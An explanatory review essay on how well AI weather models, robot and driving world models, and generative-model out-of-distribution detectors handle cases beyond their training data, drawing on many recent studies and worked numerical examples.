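The shortfall grows almost linearly with the margin, even though nobody could improve the forecast. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that growing errors do not prove a cap. But the effect is weaker when a test combines days with different forecasts. If the daily forecasts have a standard deviation of 4°C and their errors one of 1°C, each extra degree in the outcome adds about 0.06°C to the shortfall, so selection alone would not make the shortfall rise steeply.

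Zhang and colleagues checked for the dilemma in several ways. They reported errors across all weather, which gave no sign that HRES did well on records by exaggerating extremes. They counted false alarms as well as missed records. They also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better on records in these checks.

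Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that the comparison was unfair because HRES is a single physical simulation, while the AI models predict an average. This could explain why the AI models forecast too few records. In the example above, a forecast of the average, 38°C, never exceeds the record, but random draws from the correct distribution would exceed it on 16% of days.

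But it doesn't explain why the AI models had larger errors. On the days above 40°C, the random draws would also average 38°C, and because they vary around that average, their typical error would be larger than the constant forecast's. If the AI models' forecasts had been perfect averages, a single simulation could have beaten them on records only if it had some other advantage.

One possible advantage comes from the data the researchers used as the truth. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the main AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the estimates of current weather that its own forecasts start from. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives typical errors in two-day forecasts of 2020 records.

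| Model | Heat, scored against ERA5 | Heat, scored against HRES's starting data | Wind, scored against ERA5 | Wind, scored against HRES's starting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, whether HRES or the AI models are more accurate depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. For wind, HRES is more accurate with either choice of data, so the evidence that these AI models have a real weakness is stronger for wind. Zhang and colleagues also ran one heat test that is harder to dismiss because it held both models to the same standard. In that test, HRES beat a version of GraphCast that GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned on HRES's starting data.

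### Generative models on records

Sun et al. and Zhang et al. tested only single-forecast models. Both groups expected generative models to have similar trouble, since those models learn from the same past weather. Two studies published in October 2026 tested that expectation and found that generative models often did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, on heat records over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. A simple statistical correction reduced ECMWF's figure to between 9% and 16%, so its misses came largely from an easily corrected fault. But the AI models still gave better probabilities. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for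 records, which averages the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not), was 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble's, while the corrected ensemble's was 14% better.

This result also depended partly on the choice of data. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the AI models lost most of their advantage and did worse than ECMWF's ensemble at some times of day. The team therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI models did better there, missing 50% to 52% of station records entirely, while ECMWF's ensemble missed 62% to 63%.

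Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further beyond the record, at heat that exceeded it by more than two standard deviations of the local monthly maximum. Two days ahead, the four generative models they tested scored 55% to 62% better than ECMWF's ensemble. These scores alone are not strong evidence of extrapolation, because they cover every day of the year and a model can gain by avoiding false alarms. ECMWF's ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 cases that did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than ECMWF's. The evidence for the AI models was better for extreme cold, where all four outperformed ECMWF's ensemble on the cold spells that happened. Results for wind were mixed, and the smallest model did worse than ECMWF's ensemble throughout.

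These studies refute the general claim that AI models fail once weather passes a local record. They are weaker evidence of extrapolation, because a local record can be ordinary weather somewhere else. The United Kingdom first reached 40°C in July 2022, but global training data already included many days that hot in other countries. FourCastNet's partial success with storms in a new ocean suggests that models can apply what they learn from one region's weather to another region. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

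A warmer climate could bring weather that no region has had before. Sun and colleagues cite a finding by Rackow and colleagues that AI models' short-range forecasts remained fairly accurate under climate change. A short forecast starts from an atmosphere that is already warm, so the model has to predict only the next few days of change. Sun and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI models correctly predicted how the atmosphere would respond to small local disturbances unlike anything in their training data. This is good evidence that the models have learned some of the dynamics, but the disturbances were not extreme.

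### Hurricane Melissa

In October 2025, Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm. Five days earlier, Google's WeatherNext had given an 80% probability of a Category 5 landfall there, according to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa's historic landfall* (2026). The probability rose to nearly 100% three days before landfall. Other models' forecasts were still split between a weak storm heading for Haiti and a stronger one heading for Jamaica. NOAA, the US government's weather and ocean agency, reports that the National Hurricane Center's official forecast five days ahead was a Category 4 storm.

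One successful forecast cannot show that a model's probabilities are reliable, since an 80% forecast should fail one time in five. The results for the whole season are better evidence. Google DeepMind reports that the National Hurricane Center's verification ranked WeatherNext the best individual model of 2025 for track and intensity. The National Hurricane Center says that Google's average forecast was slightly better than the official one on short-range tracks, but that its forecasters predicted rapid strengthening better than the models did. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that Google's model was again the most accurate on tracks in the 2026 season up to 6 September.

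Melissa was only partly unlike the model's training data. It was the strongest hurricane known to have hit Jamaica and tied for the strongest in the Atlantic. Google DeepMind says no one had successfully predicted Category 5 strength from such a weak start before. But the world averages five to seven Category 5 storms a year, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says the model's training data included nearly 5,000 past tropical cyclones, so Category 5 strength was well within the range of that data. The place and the path from weak to strong were new, which makes the forecast an impressive recombination of familiar elements. It doesn't contradict the findings of Sun and colleagues, whose deprived models were trained without strong tropical storms from any part of the world.

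The way WeatherNext predicts intensity may also have helped. In a report published with Alet's *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), the paper on the model, a referee points out that WeatherNext estimates a storm's strength from the state of the atmosphere but does not use that estimate in later steps. The model can therefore predict Category 5 winds without reproducing them on its coarse grid. Google DeepMind says it is still an open question how the model predicts intensity so well at this resolution.

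Forecast winds on the grid are often too weak. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested the method behind WeatherNext 2 on tropical cyclones from 2025. It located about 90% of the 41 storms compared more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble did, but it underestimated peak winds, as GenCast did. Part of this weakness may come from the training data. ERA5 itself makes cyclones too weak, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would still underestimate the strength of real storms.

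### Simulated extremes and hybrid models

Developers can give rare events extra weight in training, but this doesn't help with an event that the data lack. A physics-based model can supply the missing examples. In ensemble boosting, researchers rerun a simulation that is heading towards an extreme many times from slightly different starting conditions, which can produce even stronger extremes. They can then add these to an AI model's training data. Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both consider this promising, and FourCastNet's much better results when its training data included strong storms suggest why. The AI model would still depend on the physics-based model's simulations of weather that nobody has observed.

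A hybrid model builds part of the physics into the forecast. NeuralGCM, for example, calculates large-scale air movements from equations and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. As with the built-in arithmetic that helped Li, Liu and colleagues' network predict fast balls, the equations should extrapolate, but the learned part may not. Sun and colleagues warn against assuming that hybrids can predict unprecedented storms without testing them on such storms.

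Other hybrids combine the two approaches more loosely. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A synergistic approach*, used constraints from atmospheric dynamics in an AI ensemble and predicted cyclone tracks better than ECMWF's ensemble. But AI models were already good at predicting tracks, even the versions of FourCastNet trained with some data withheld.

Changes in training can reduce how much AI models underestimate cyclone intensity. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* reports that an AI model fine-tuned on sequences of several steps predicted tracks well but made cyclones far too weak. Fine-tuning on single steps kept most of the improvement in tracks and brought intensity close to that of the physics-based model. This suggests that some AI models make storms too weak because of how developers train them, even when their data contain strong storms. ECMWF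 has also built a prototype that uses a second learned model to strengthen the storms in its AI forecasts. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that this substantially reduces the error, but that the timing of the most extreme strengthening remains hard to predict.

Researchers could test these remedies more directly by adapting Sun and colleagues' experiment. They could train WeatherNext 2 and a hybrid model on data without strong tropical storms, then check whether either gives a Category 5 storm a reasonable probability. They could also add simulated strong storms to the reduced training set. If the models then predicted real Category 5 storms about as well as models trained on the full record, forecasters would have good reason to use simulations to prepare for storms stronger than any observed.

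## Predicting the results of a robot's or a car's actions

A robot's world model has to predict the effects of an intervention, such as the robot moving its arm in a particular way, whereas a weather model predicts an atmosphere that nobody is controlling. This kind of world model, called action-conditioned, receives a camera image of the scene and a sequence of actions, such as the positions the robot's hands will move through, and generates a video of what the camera would see. Many developers start with a general video model and train it further on recordings of robots. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, warn that such a model can produce a plausible video that is wrong about which things touch each other.

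The world model can take the robot's place in a test. A robot's controller, which roboticists call a policy, is the program that chooses actions based on camera pictures and an instruction. The controller chooses an action based on the first picture, the world model generates the next few pictures, and the controller uses those to choose its next action. At the end, a person or another AI model judges whether the video shows the robot completing the task.

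### Why developers want a substitute for trials

Real trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a controller whose 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. To be 95% confident that a controller causes an accident in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without an accident. At the same rate, those attempts would take 120 hours, and the developer would have to repeat them for every new version. Some situations, such as a child running in front of a car, are too dangerous to stage.

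Conventional physics simulators can stage new situations, but someone has to build a digital version of every object, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate. A video model has learned what thousands of objects look like and roughly how they behave. Researchers hope it can also predict what happens when a robot handles those objects in ways that nobody has recorded.

### Success rates that track real robots

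In *WorldEval*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a general video model, Wan 2.1, using 1,400 recordings of a two-armed robot. They ran four controllers on the real robot and inside the model, with 40 attempts per task. On three tasks with cups and blocks, the correlation between success rates on the real robot and in the model averaged 0.94, compared with 0.41 for a physics simulator of the same tasks.

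However, each correlation is based on only four controllers. Even if the two sets of success rates were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.887, the lowest of the three, would occur about 6% of the time. The video model also receives the controller's internal activity instead of the movements the controller commands, so it might learn which patterns of activity go with success without modeling what the arm does to the cup.

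A larger study from Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), tested unfamiliar scenes. The researchers trained the video model Veo 2 further on robot recordings and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the model accurately ranked eight versions of a controller. To create unfamiliar scenes, the researchers used an image editor to change the first picture, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or a new object for the robot to pick up. They built the same scenes in the laboratory to see what the real robot would do.

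For the best controller, the model correctly predicted that the soft toys would affect the success rate least, the cloth more and the new object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. The model also compared five controllers well when the change was the cloth or the soft toys. With new objects, all the controllers did so badly that it was hard to tell them apart.

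The new objects, such as a teacup and a toy jeep, had not appeared in the controllers' training data. But Veo was trained on a huge collection of videos that probably included many teacups and toys, so it may have succeeded by recombining parts of its training data. Each simulated attempt lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

Choromanski and colleagues also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it when told to close the laptop. The real robot did the same when the researchers staged these scenes with props. This is useful evidence that a world model can be used to find hazards before anyone gets hurt, but the study gives only examples, not rates of missed hazards or false alarms. In both examples, the model mainly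 had to predict where the controller would move the arm, not whether the screen would break.

*PrimeSim* (2026) reports even closer agreement. Its world model ranked eight controllers in exactly the right order, and its predicted success rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points. But the correct answers came from a physics simulator, so the result shows that the world model can imitate that simulator. It doesn't show how well either one predicts the results of a real robot's actions.

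### Rare events on the road

Developers of self-driving cars have an even stronger reason to want simulated trials, because ordinary driving produces very few crashes. A world model trained on driving records therefore also has few crashes to learn from. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes adding simulated footage of collisions and cars leaving the road to the training data. Its developers also used a video model to generate new versions of 10,000 real driving clips, with different weather, traffic and hazards.

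These crashes, like the simulated storms in a weather model's training data, are only as realistic as the model that produced them. They are difficult to check against real crashes because data on real crashes is scarce, which is also why developers needed the simulation.

A generated crash may also be a fault in the video. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *WM-Cov* that some dangerous-looking events in this kind of test were real failures of the driving system, while others were artefacts that gave no evidence of a failure. Suppose one drive in 1,000 would really end in a collision, and the world model shows every such collision but also generates a false one in 1% of safe drives. About ten of every eleven collisions it shows would then be false. A developer who counted them all would greatly overestimate the danger, and one who trained the car to avoid them could make it worse at real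 driving.

### Real recordings as the answer key

Predicted and real success rates can match even if the individual predictions are wrong. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared generated videos with recordings of what really happened. Each model was given the first frame of a recording and the exact actions that followed. The 335 recordings show human hands and two kinds of robot doing tasks such as picking up fruit, hanging towels and pouring water. Most last about two minutes and contain several attempts, around 40% of which failed.

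All seven models were much better at predicting the arm or hand than the object it was handling. On one robot, over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89 out of 100 for the position of the arms and 45 for the position of the objects, while IRASim scored 79 and 29. The actions largely determine where the arm goes, so predicting its position is mostly geometry, but where the object goes also depends on how it slips, bends or falls. Objects are also smaller than arms and the gripper often hides them, which may account for part of the gap.

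The predictions got worse over time. GE-Sim 2.0, the best model on this robot, had an overall score of 86 for the first 10 seconds and 63 for the first 120. The second score includes those first 10 seconds, so the later part must have scored below 63. The other models scored between 27 and 35 over the 120 seconds. Each new stretch of video starts from images the model generated itself, so a small error in a cup's position can lead to a missed grasp a minute later.

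Duan and colleagues also scored whether each attempt had the right result, for example whether the apple was in the basket. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 60 on full-length recordings. Even that score may be too high, because the test also gives credit for objects the robot never touched. On the recordings of human hands, one model's score for results stayed at about 56 while its score for positions fell from 57 to 24, so some of its correct results probably depended little on simulating the hand.

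### Failed grasps that become successes

In one recording, the real gripper closed without grasping the fruit, but the generated video showed it picking the fruit up. Duan and colleagues do not report how often this error occurred and did not test its cause. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this error optimism bias and found it across the 12 models and settings they tested. They suggest it comes from the training data, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations because developers tend to leave failures out.

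Suppose a gripper arrives slightly off-centre, in a way that is ten times as common in failed grasps as in successful ones. If 5% of the grasps in the training data failed, this grasp has a 34% chance of failing, so the most likely video shows a success. If 40% failed, its chance of failing is 87%. A model trained on the first set of data could therefore be well calibrated for expert demonstrations but badly underestimate how often such grasps fail under a new, less skilled controller.

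In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different training data would help. Their main model also predicts a score for how well an attempt will turn out. After further training on the usual data, it gave success-like scores to 80% of 484 attempts that had failed in a physics simulator. The researchers then altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early, and ran each altered version to see what happened. Four models trained on the results gave success-like scores to 30% to 43% of the failures.

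One of the models wrongly rejected more successes than before, 38% instead of 31%, but its lower scores were not just a general drop, because it also became better at telling successes from failures. Its chance of scoring a random success above a random failure rose from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 74%. The improvement was smaller on two other groups of tasks, for which the model had seen no altered actions, and on a third group it still did no better than guessing.

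The researchers also tested a video model on a real robot arm moving a cup. Before it was trained on altered actions, the model generated a video closer to success than to failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts. That number fell to 10 for one retrained model and 12 for another.

The shortage of failures is therefore probably part of the cause, but the kind of failure added also matters. Xu and colleagues compared altered demonstrations with the same number of failures from the controller's own attempts. The gap between the average scores for successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the controller's own failures. If the training data show only one action from each starting position, a model can predict the result from the position alone. Altered demonstrations prevent this by showing different actions, with different results, from the same position. This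 supports the view that the usual data are consistent with several rules, and that a few well-chosen interventions can help distinguish them.

### How a flawed model can still rank controllers

Optimism bias seems to conflict with the high correlations in the earlier studies, but the two are compatible. Suppose a controller really succeeds in a share s of its attempts. If the model turns a share a of the failures into successes, and a share b of the successes into failures, the success rate inside the model is

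$$\hat{s}=s(1-b)+(1-s)a=a+(1-a-b)\,s$$

This is a straight line, so if a and b are the same for every controller and add up to less than 1, the simulated and real success rates have a correlation of 1, apart from chance variation, no matter how often the model is wrong.

| The model's errors | Controller that really succeeds 20% of the time | Controller that really succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
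| None | 20% | 80% |
| 80% of failures become successes, 10% of successes become failures | 82% | 88% |
| 10% of failures become successes, 50% of successes become failures | 18% | 42% |

The model in the second row ranks the controllers correctly but misses four out of five failures. The difference between the controllers' success rates shrinks from 60 percentage points to 6, so a developer would need roughly 80 times as many attempts to detect it. The third row resembles the Google DeepMind study, where the simulated success rates were too low. A model can therefore turn some failures into successes and still underestimate how often a controller succeeds, because glitches in the video spoil many attempts that would have worked.

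The ranking could also be wrong if the model's errors differ between controllers. The model may wrongly predict success more often for a controller that narrowly misses its target than for one that misses by a wide margin. A planner that searches for actions with good predicted results is especially likely to be misled, because it will tend to find actions whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good. High correlations for existing controllers are good evidence that a world model can help to choose among similar ones, but much weaker evidence that it can predict a particular failure or judge a new kind of controller.

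### Which measures identify a reliable simulator

Developers want a quick way to tell which world models to trust. Ma and colleagues built WMBench to compare automatic measures of video quality with human judgements of 324,000 generated clips, which were joined into longer attempts. The judges gave up to three points, mainly for matching the real result and partly for visual quality.

| Automatic measure | Correlation with the human score |
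|---|---|
| Objects keep the same appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspective, light and depth look right | 0.86 |
| The video follows the instruction | 0.84 |
| Contact between robot and object looks right to an AI judge | −0.11 |
| The background stays the same | −0.45 |

A steady background was a bad sign because the background is perfectly steady in a video where nothing moves. The AI judge of physical contact was of little use, which matters because world models fail most often on contact.

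The top of the table does not establish that good-looking models are reliable, because the human score includes a point for visual quality. Measures of appearance would therefore correlate with that score to some extent even if they were unrelated to whether the predicted result was correct. Yang and colleagues scored visual quality separately from how well a model followed the actions, and found that visual quality was a poor guide to whether it followed them. They also found that larger models did not reliably follow actions better.

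General video models can also produce realistic video of the wrong outcome. In a small pilot study by Yang and colleagues, people checked whether objects and backgrounds stayed consistent in 30 scenes. Happy Horse, a general model that takes written instructions, passed 93% of these checks, while DreamDojo-2B, a model built for robots, passed 24%. But Happy Horse often showed an action succeeding when the instructions described one that should fail.

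General models also get worse as their videos get longer. Ma and colleagues found that several began with plausible video but lost track of objects or the camera's viewpoint within 40 seconds. Giving one of these models a memory that always kept the first picture made its videos much closer to the real recordings throughout. This suggests that developers can reduce some of the decline by changing a model's design, without giving it more knowledge of physics.

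### What nobody has measured

*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar et al., 2026) surveys 160 tests of robots and world models. In 113 of them, a controller acts and the test counts its successes. Another 43 score the quality of predictions without anyone acting on them. Physics-IQ, for example, measures how realistic the physics is in generated videos, so a high score does not show that a robot could rely on the model. Only four tests turn predictions into actions and check the results. The survey also found that almost no test measures whether a model can predict what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

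A model can do well on fixed inputs and fail once a controller starts responding to its output. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of 200 papers, warns that such a model may "drift catastrophically". WorldOracle uses real recordings, but it replays fixed actions, so it does not measure this effect. It also has only one real result for each starting position. Xu and colleagues compare different actions from the same start, but their main comparison includes only 30 of their failed attempts on a real robot.

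To find out whether world models can replace real trials, researchers would need to combine these methods. They could train a model on fully catalogued data that leaves out whole kinds of interaction, such as pouring liquids or handling slippery objects. They would then choose new controllers, including bad ones, and record the model's prediction for each attempt before running that attempt on a real robot. From each starting position, the robot would try several actions, some of which should fail.

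The researchers should report what share of real failures the model predicted, how many false alarms it gave and whether its probabilities were calibrated, separately for familiar and withheld interactions. They should also compare it with a simple forecast that uses only each controller's past success rate. If the model beat that forecast on the withheld interactions, they could calculate how many real trials its predictions replace. They would have to stage at least some accidents with dummies and breakable props, because a model never tested against real crashes could be wrong about them without anyone knowing.

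## Whether a model can tell that a case is unfamiliar

A model that fails outside its data could still be safe to use if it gave a warning, so that a person could take over. Models trained without strong storms gave no such warning in their storm forecasts. One obvious warning sign is that the model assigns a situation a low probability. For example, a generative model of driving footage should assign a high probability to an ordinary street and a very low one to an aeroplane on the road.

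### House numbers more likely than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that using a model's likelihoods to detect unfamiliar images can fail badly. They trained three kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood of house-number pictures from another set, SVHN. All three models assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

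Each picture consists of 3,072 values, one for each of three colours at 1,024 pixels. The model Glow needed an average of 3.464 bits per value for photographs it had not seen and 2.389 for pictures of house numbers. Compressed with Glow, the average picture of a house number would take up about 3,300 fewer bits than the average photograph. A model trained on house numbers did not have the same problem, as it gave photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

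Pictures of house numbers are simpler, with less variation between pixels. Making a picture greyer raised its likelihood under the model trained on photographs, and pictures of a single plain colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension (fewer bits mean higher likelihood).

Newer models have the same fault. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a flow-matching model, a close relative of a diffusion model, on the same photographs. The model gives a randomly chosen house number a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen photograph 89.5% of the time.

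### Dense regions that hold almost no samples

Models trained on the photographs don't generate pictures of house numbers, even though they assign such pictures a high likelihood. This is possible because the likelihood of a picture is a density, or probability per unit of volume, and a region can have a high density but so little volume that samples almost never fall there.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, explain this with a Gaussian distribution. Suppose a model draws each of 3,072 numbers independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The densest point is the centre, where every number is 0. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is nearly always close to √3,072, or about 55. More than 99.9% of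 samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre. The difference in log density between the centre and a typical sample x is

$$\log p(0)-\log p(x)=\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2}\approx\frac{3072}{2}=1536\text{ nats}$$

The centre is therefore e¹⁵³⁶ times as dense as the places where samples fall. But halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷², or about e²¹²⁹, so the inner half contains almost none of the probability despite its higher density.

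Suppose a set of unfamiliar pictures has the same average as the training pictures but a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1. These pictures lie about 50 units from the centre, where the model almost never generates anything, yet their log density is on average 292 nats higher than that of the model's own samples. Similarly, the house numbers have an average close to that of the photographs and a variance 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs. Their calculation is approximate and covers a restricted version of Glow, but it correctly predicts which sets of pictures get the higher likelihood.

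### Attempts to correct the likelihood

The 2019 paper proposes testing for typicality, which means flagging a picture if its likelihood is unusually low or high compared with the training data. This test would flag a point at the centre of the Gaussian, but not an unfamiliar picture whose likelihood is ordinary.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead compare the likelihoods from two models. They had found that the likelihood a model gave to bacterial DNA depended heavily on how often the letters G and C occurred, which is a poor guide to whether the bacterium is familiar. They therefore trained a second model on sequences with random mutations. The mutations destroy finer patterns but preserve much of the variation in how often G and C occur, so subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the first's should leave mainly the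 effect of the finer patterns.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) estimates the volume that likelihood leaves out from the number of directions in which a picture can vary while remaining probable. Suppose that familiar pictures lie on a sheet 1 unit long, 1 unit wide and 0.001 thick, while unfamiliar ones lie along a thread 1 unit long and 0.001 across. The thread has a thousandth of the sheet's volume, so a model could give the thread 100 times the sheet's density and still generate pictures there only a tenth as often. The paper's method flags a picture as unfamiliar if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but the picture can vary in unusually few directions.

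### Why a perfect density would not be enough

Better models may still need such corrections. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the true density doesn't identify unusual cases, because a case's density depends on how we choose to describe it.

Suppose balls roll at speeds spread evenly between 1 and 4 metres per second. The density is the same at every speed in that range, so no ball looks unusual. If we record the square of the speed instead, the fast balls are spread over a wider range of values. The density at speed 4 is then a quarter of the density at speed 1, so the fast balls look unusual. If we record the square root, the density at speed 4 is twice the density at speed 1, so the slow balls look unusual. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change in how the data are recorded can produce any ranking of the cases,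 and that typicality has the same weakness.

A ball at speed 6 has zero density in all three descriptions, so the argument applies to rare cases but not impossible ones. Kamkari and colleagues think it very plausible that no picture belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which would make SVHN's house numbers impossible under CIFAR-10's true distribution. Le Lan and Dinh had earlier cautioned against assuming this, because even slight random noise in the pictures would give every picture some density. Trained models also usually give every picture some density, so impossible cases are hard to tell from rare ones in practice.

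The ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the description, because a change of description multiplies both by the same factor. But the second density is a guess about what unfamiliar cases look like. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show how much such a guess matters. A better model of the familiar data can even be worse at detecting unfamiliar cases. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A correct model of the familiar values gives the unfamiliar value the lower density in about 85% of random pairs. A model wrongly centred far below 0 does so in about 92%, because it gives higher values lower densities and the unfamiliar values happen to be high.

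### The best detectors so far

Many detectors for diffusion models add noise to a picture, have the model remove it and measure how closely the result matches the original. A poor match is not a reliable sign of an unfamiliar picture, because models don't always restore unfamiliar pictures less accurately than familiar ones. The earlier example model was trained on two single-pixel pictures, with brightness 0 and 1. When the noise is strong, its output is close to 0.5 for any input, so it restores an unfamiliar pixel of 0.5 more accurately than either of its training pictures.

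*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves a general version of this result. As a second signal, its detector measures how strongly the network's internal activity responds to small changes in the noisy picture. In the pixel example, the noisy picture could have come from more than one training picture, so the model's output is sensitive to small changes even when its guess is accurate.

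The table shows how well several methods detect unfamiliar pictures when a model is trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Warning sign | Tested by | House numbers | Celebrities' faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.105 | 0.496 |
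| Unusually low or high likelihood | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.790 | 0.421 |
| Likelihood ratio | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.299 | 0.396 |
| Likelihood and directions of variation | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.936 | 0.655 |
| Picture doesn't map back to ordinary noise | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.946 | 0.671 |
| Restoration error and sensitivity | Javid and colleagues | 0.986 | 0.872 |

These studies used different models, so small differences between rows mean little. The likelihood ratio may also do better with the kind of model Ren and colleagues designed it for. Still, all four methods that beat guessing on house numbers, the best-known failure case, do worse on faces.

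DUO averaged 0.897 across 12 pairs of picture sets, while *EigenScore* (2025), the strongest earlier method in the comparison, averaged 0.838. But DUO scored only 0.544 when a model trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with more categories, had to flag faces. Resizing the pictures can also inflate such scores. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector that scored 0.999 at telling faces from CIFAR-10 photographs when its developers enlarged the smaller pictures, which blurs them, but 0.502 when the larger pictures were shrunk instead.

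The highest scores come from networks trained on far more pictures than the familiar set. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the features of a large pretrained network to measure how far a picture is from the familiar ones. With the best network, the score averaged 0.990 over nine pairs. Such a network was probably trained on many faces and printed digits, so it already has features that distinguish them from animals and vehicles. The method is useful when a case is new to a small specialised model but familiar to a large one. The result is much weaker evidence that a large model could tell when something is absent from its own training data.

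### Disagreement among models

Another possible warning is disagreement among several models trained separately on the same data. For a yes-or-no question, we can split the uncertainty of their average forecast into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}H(p_i)}_{\text{uncertainty within each model}}+\underbrace{\left[H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}H(p_i)\right]}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

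Here $p_i$ is the forecast of model $i$, $\bar p$ is the average of the $m$ forecasts, and $H$ is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50% forecast and 0 for a forecast of 0% or 100%.

| Two models' forecasts of rain | Uncertainty within each model | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0% and 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1% and 1% | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

In the top row, both models give rain an even chance, as they should if similar days in the data were wet half the time. In the middle row, they have learned different rules, so at least one is wrong. In the bottom row, the models agree but could both have learned the same wrong rule. For example, if five networks all learned to cap a ball's speed at 4 metres per second, they would agree that a ball moving at 6 metres per second travels 4 metres in a second.

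Models shared errors of this kind on the house numbers. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained five copies of Glow from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods, but the house numbers still received higher likelihoods than the familiar pictures. Bomatter and colleagues also trained five models and found that the models disagreed about as much on familiar pictures as on unfamiliar ones. A score that combined the average likelihood with this disagreement did worse than guessing at detecting house numbers (0.332).

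Li and colleagues add that disagreement between models shrinks as training data accumulate. With enough data of one kind, the models all end up with the same parameters and make the same predictions, even on unfamiliar cases. In their experiment with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made this kind of uncertainty less useful for detecting unfamiliar cases. The argument is weaker for networks flexible enough to fit the same data in several ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers whose accuracy was very similar on ordinary photographs but varied more on pixelated ones. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right, though disagreement is still a good reason for caution.

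### Confidence on a different mix of questions

A language model can also output a confidence percentage with each answer, and its developers can check these percentages on questions with known answers. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on every question, but answers 98% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly. If five-sixths of the test questions are easy, it is right exactly 90% of the time and looks calibrated. If half of a user's questions are hard, it is right only 74% of the time, even though its accuracy on each kind of question has not changed.

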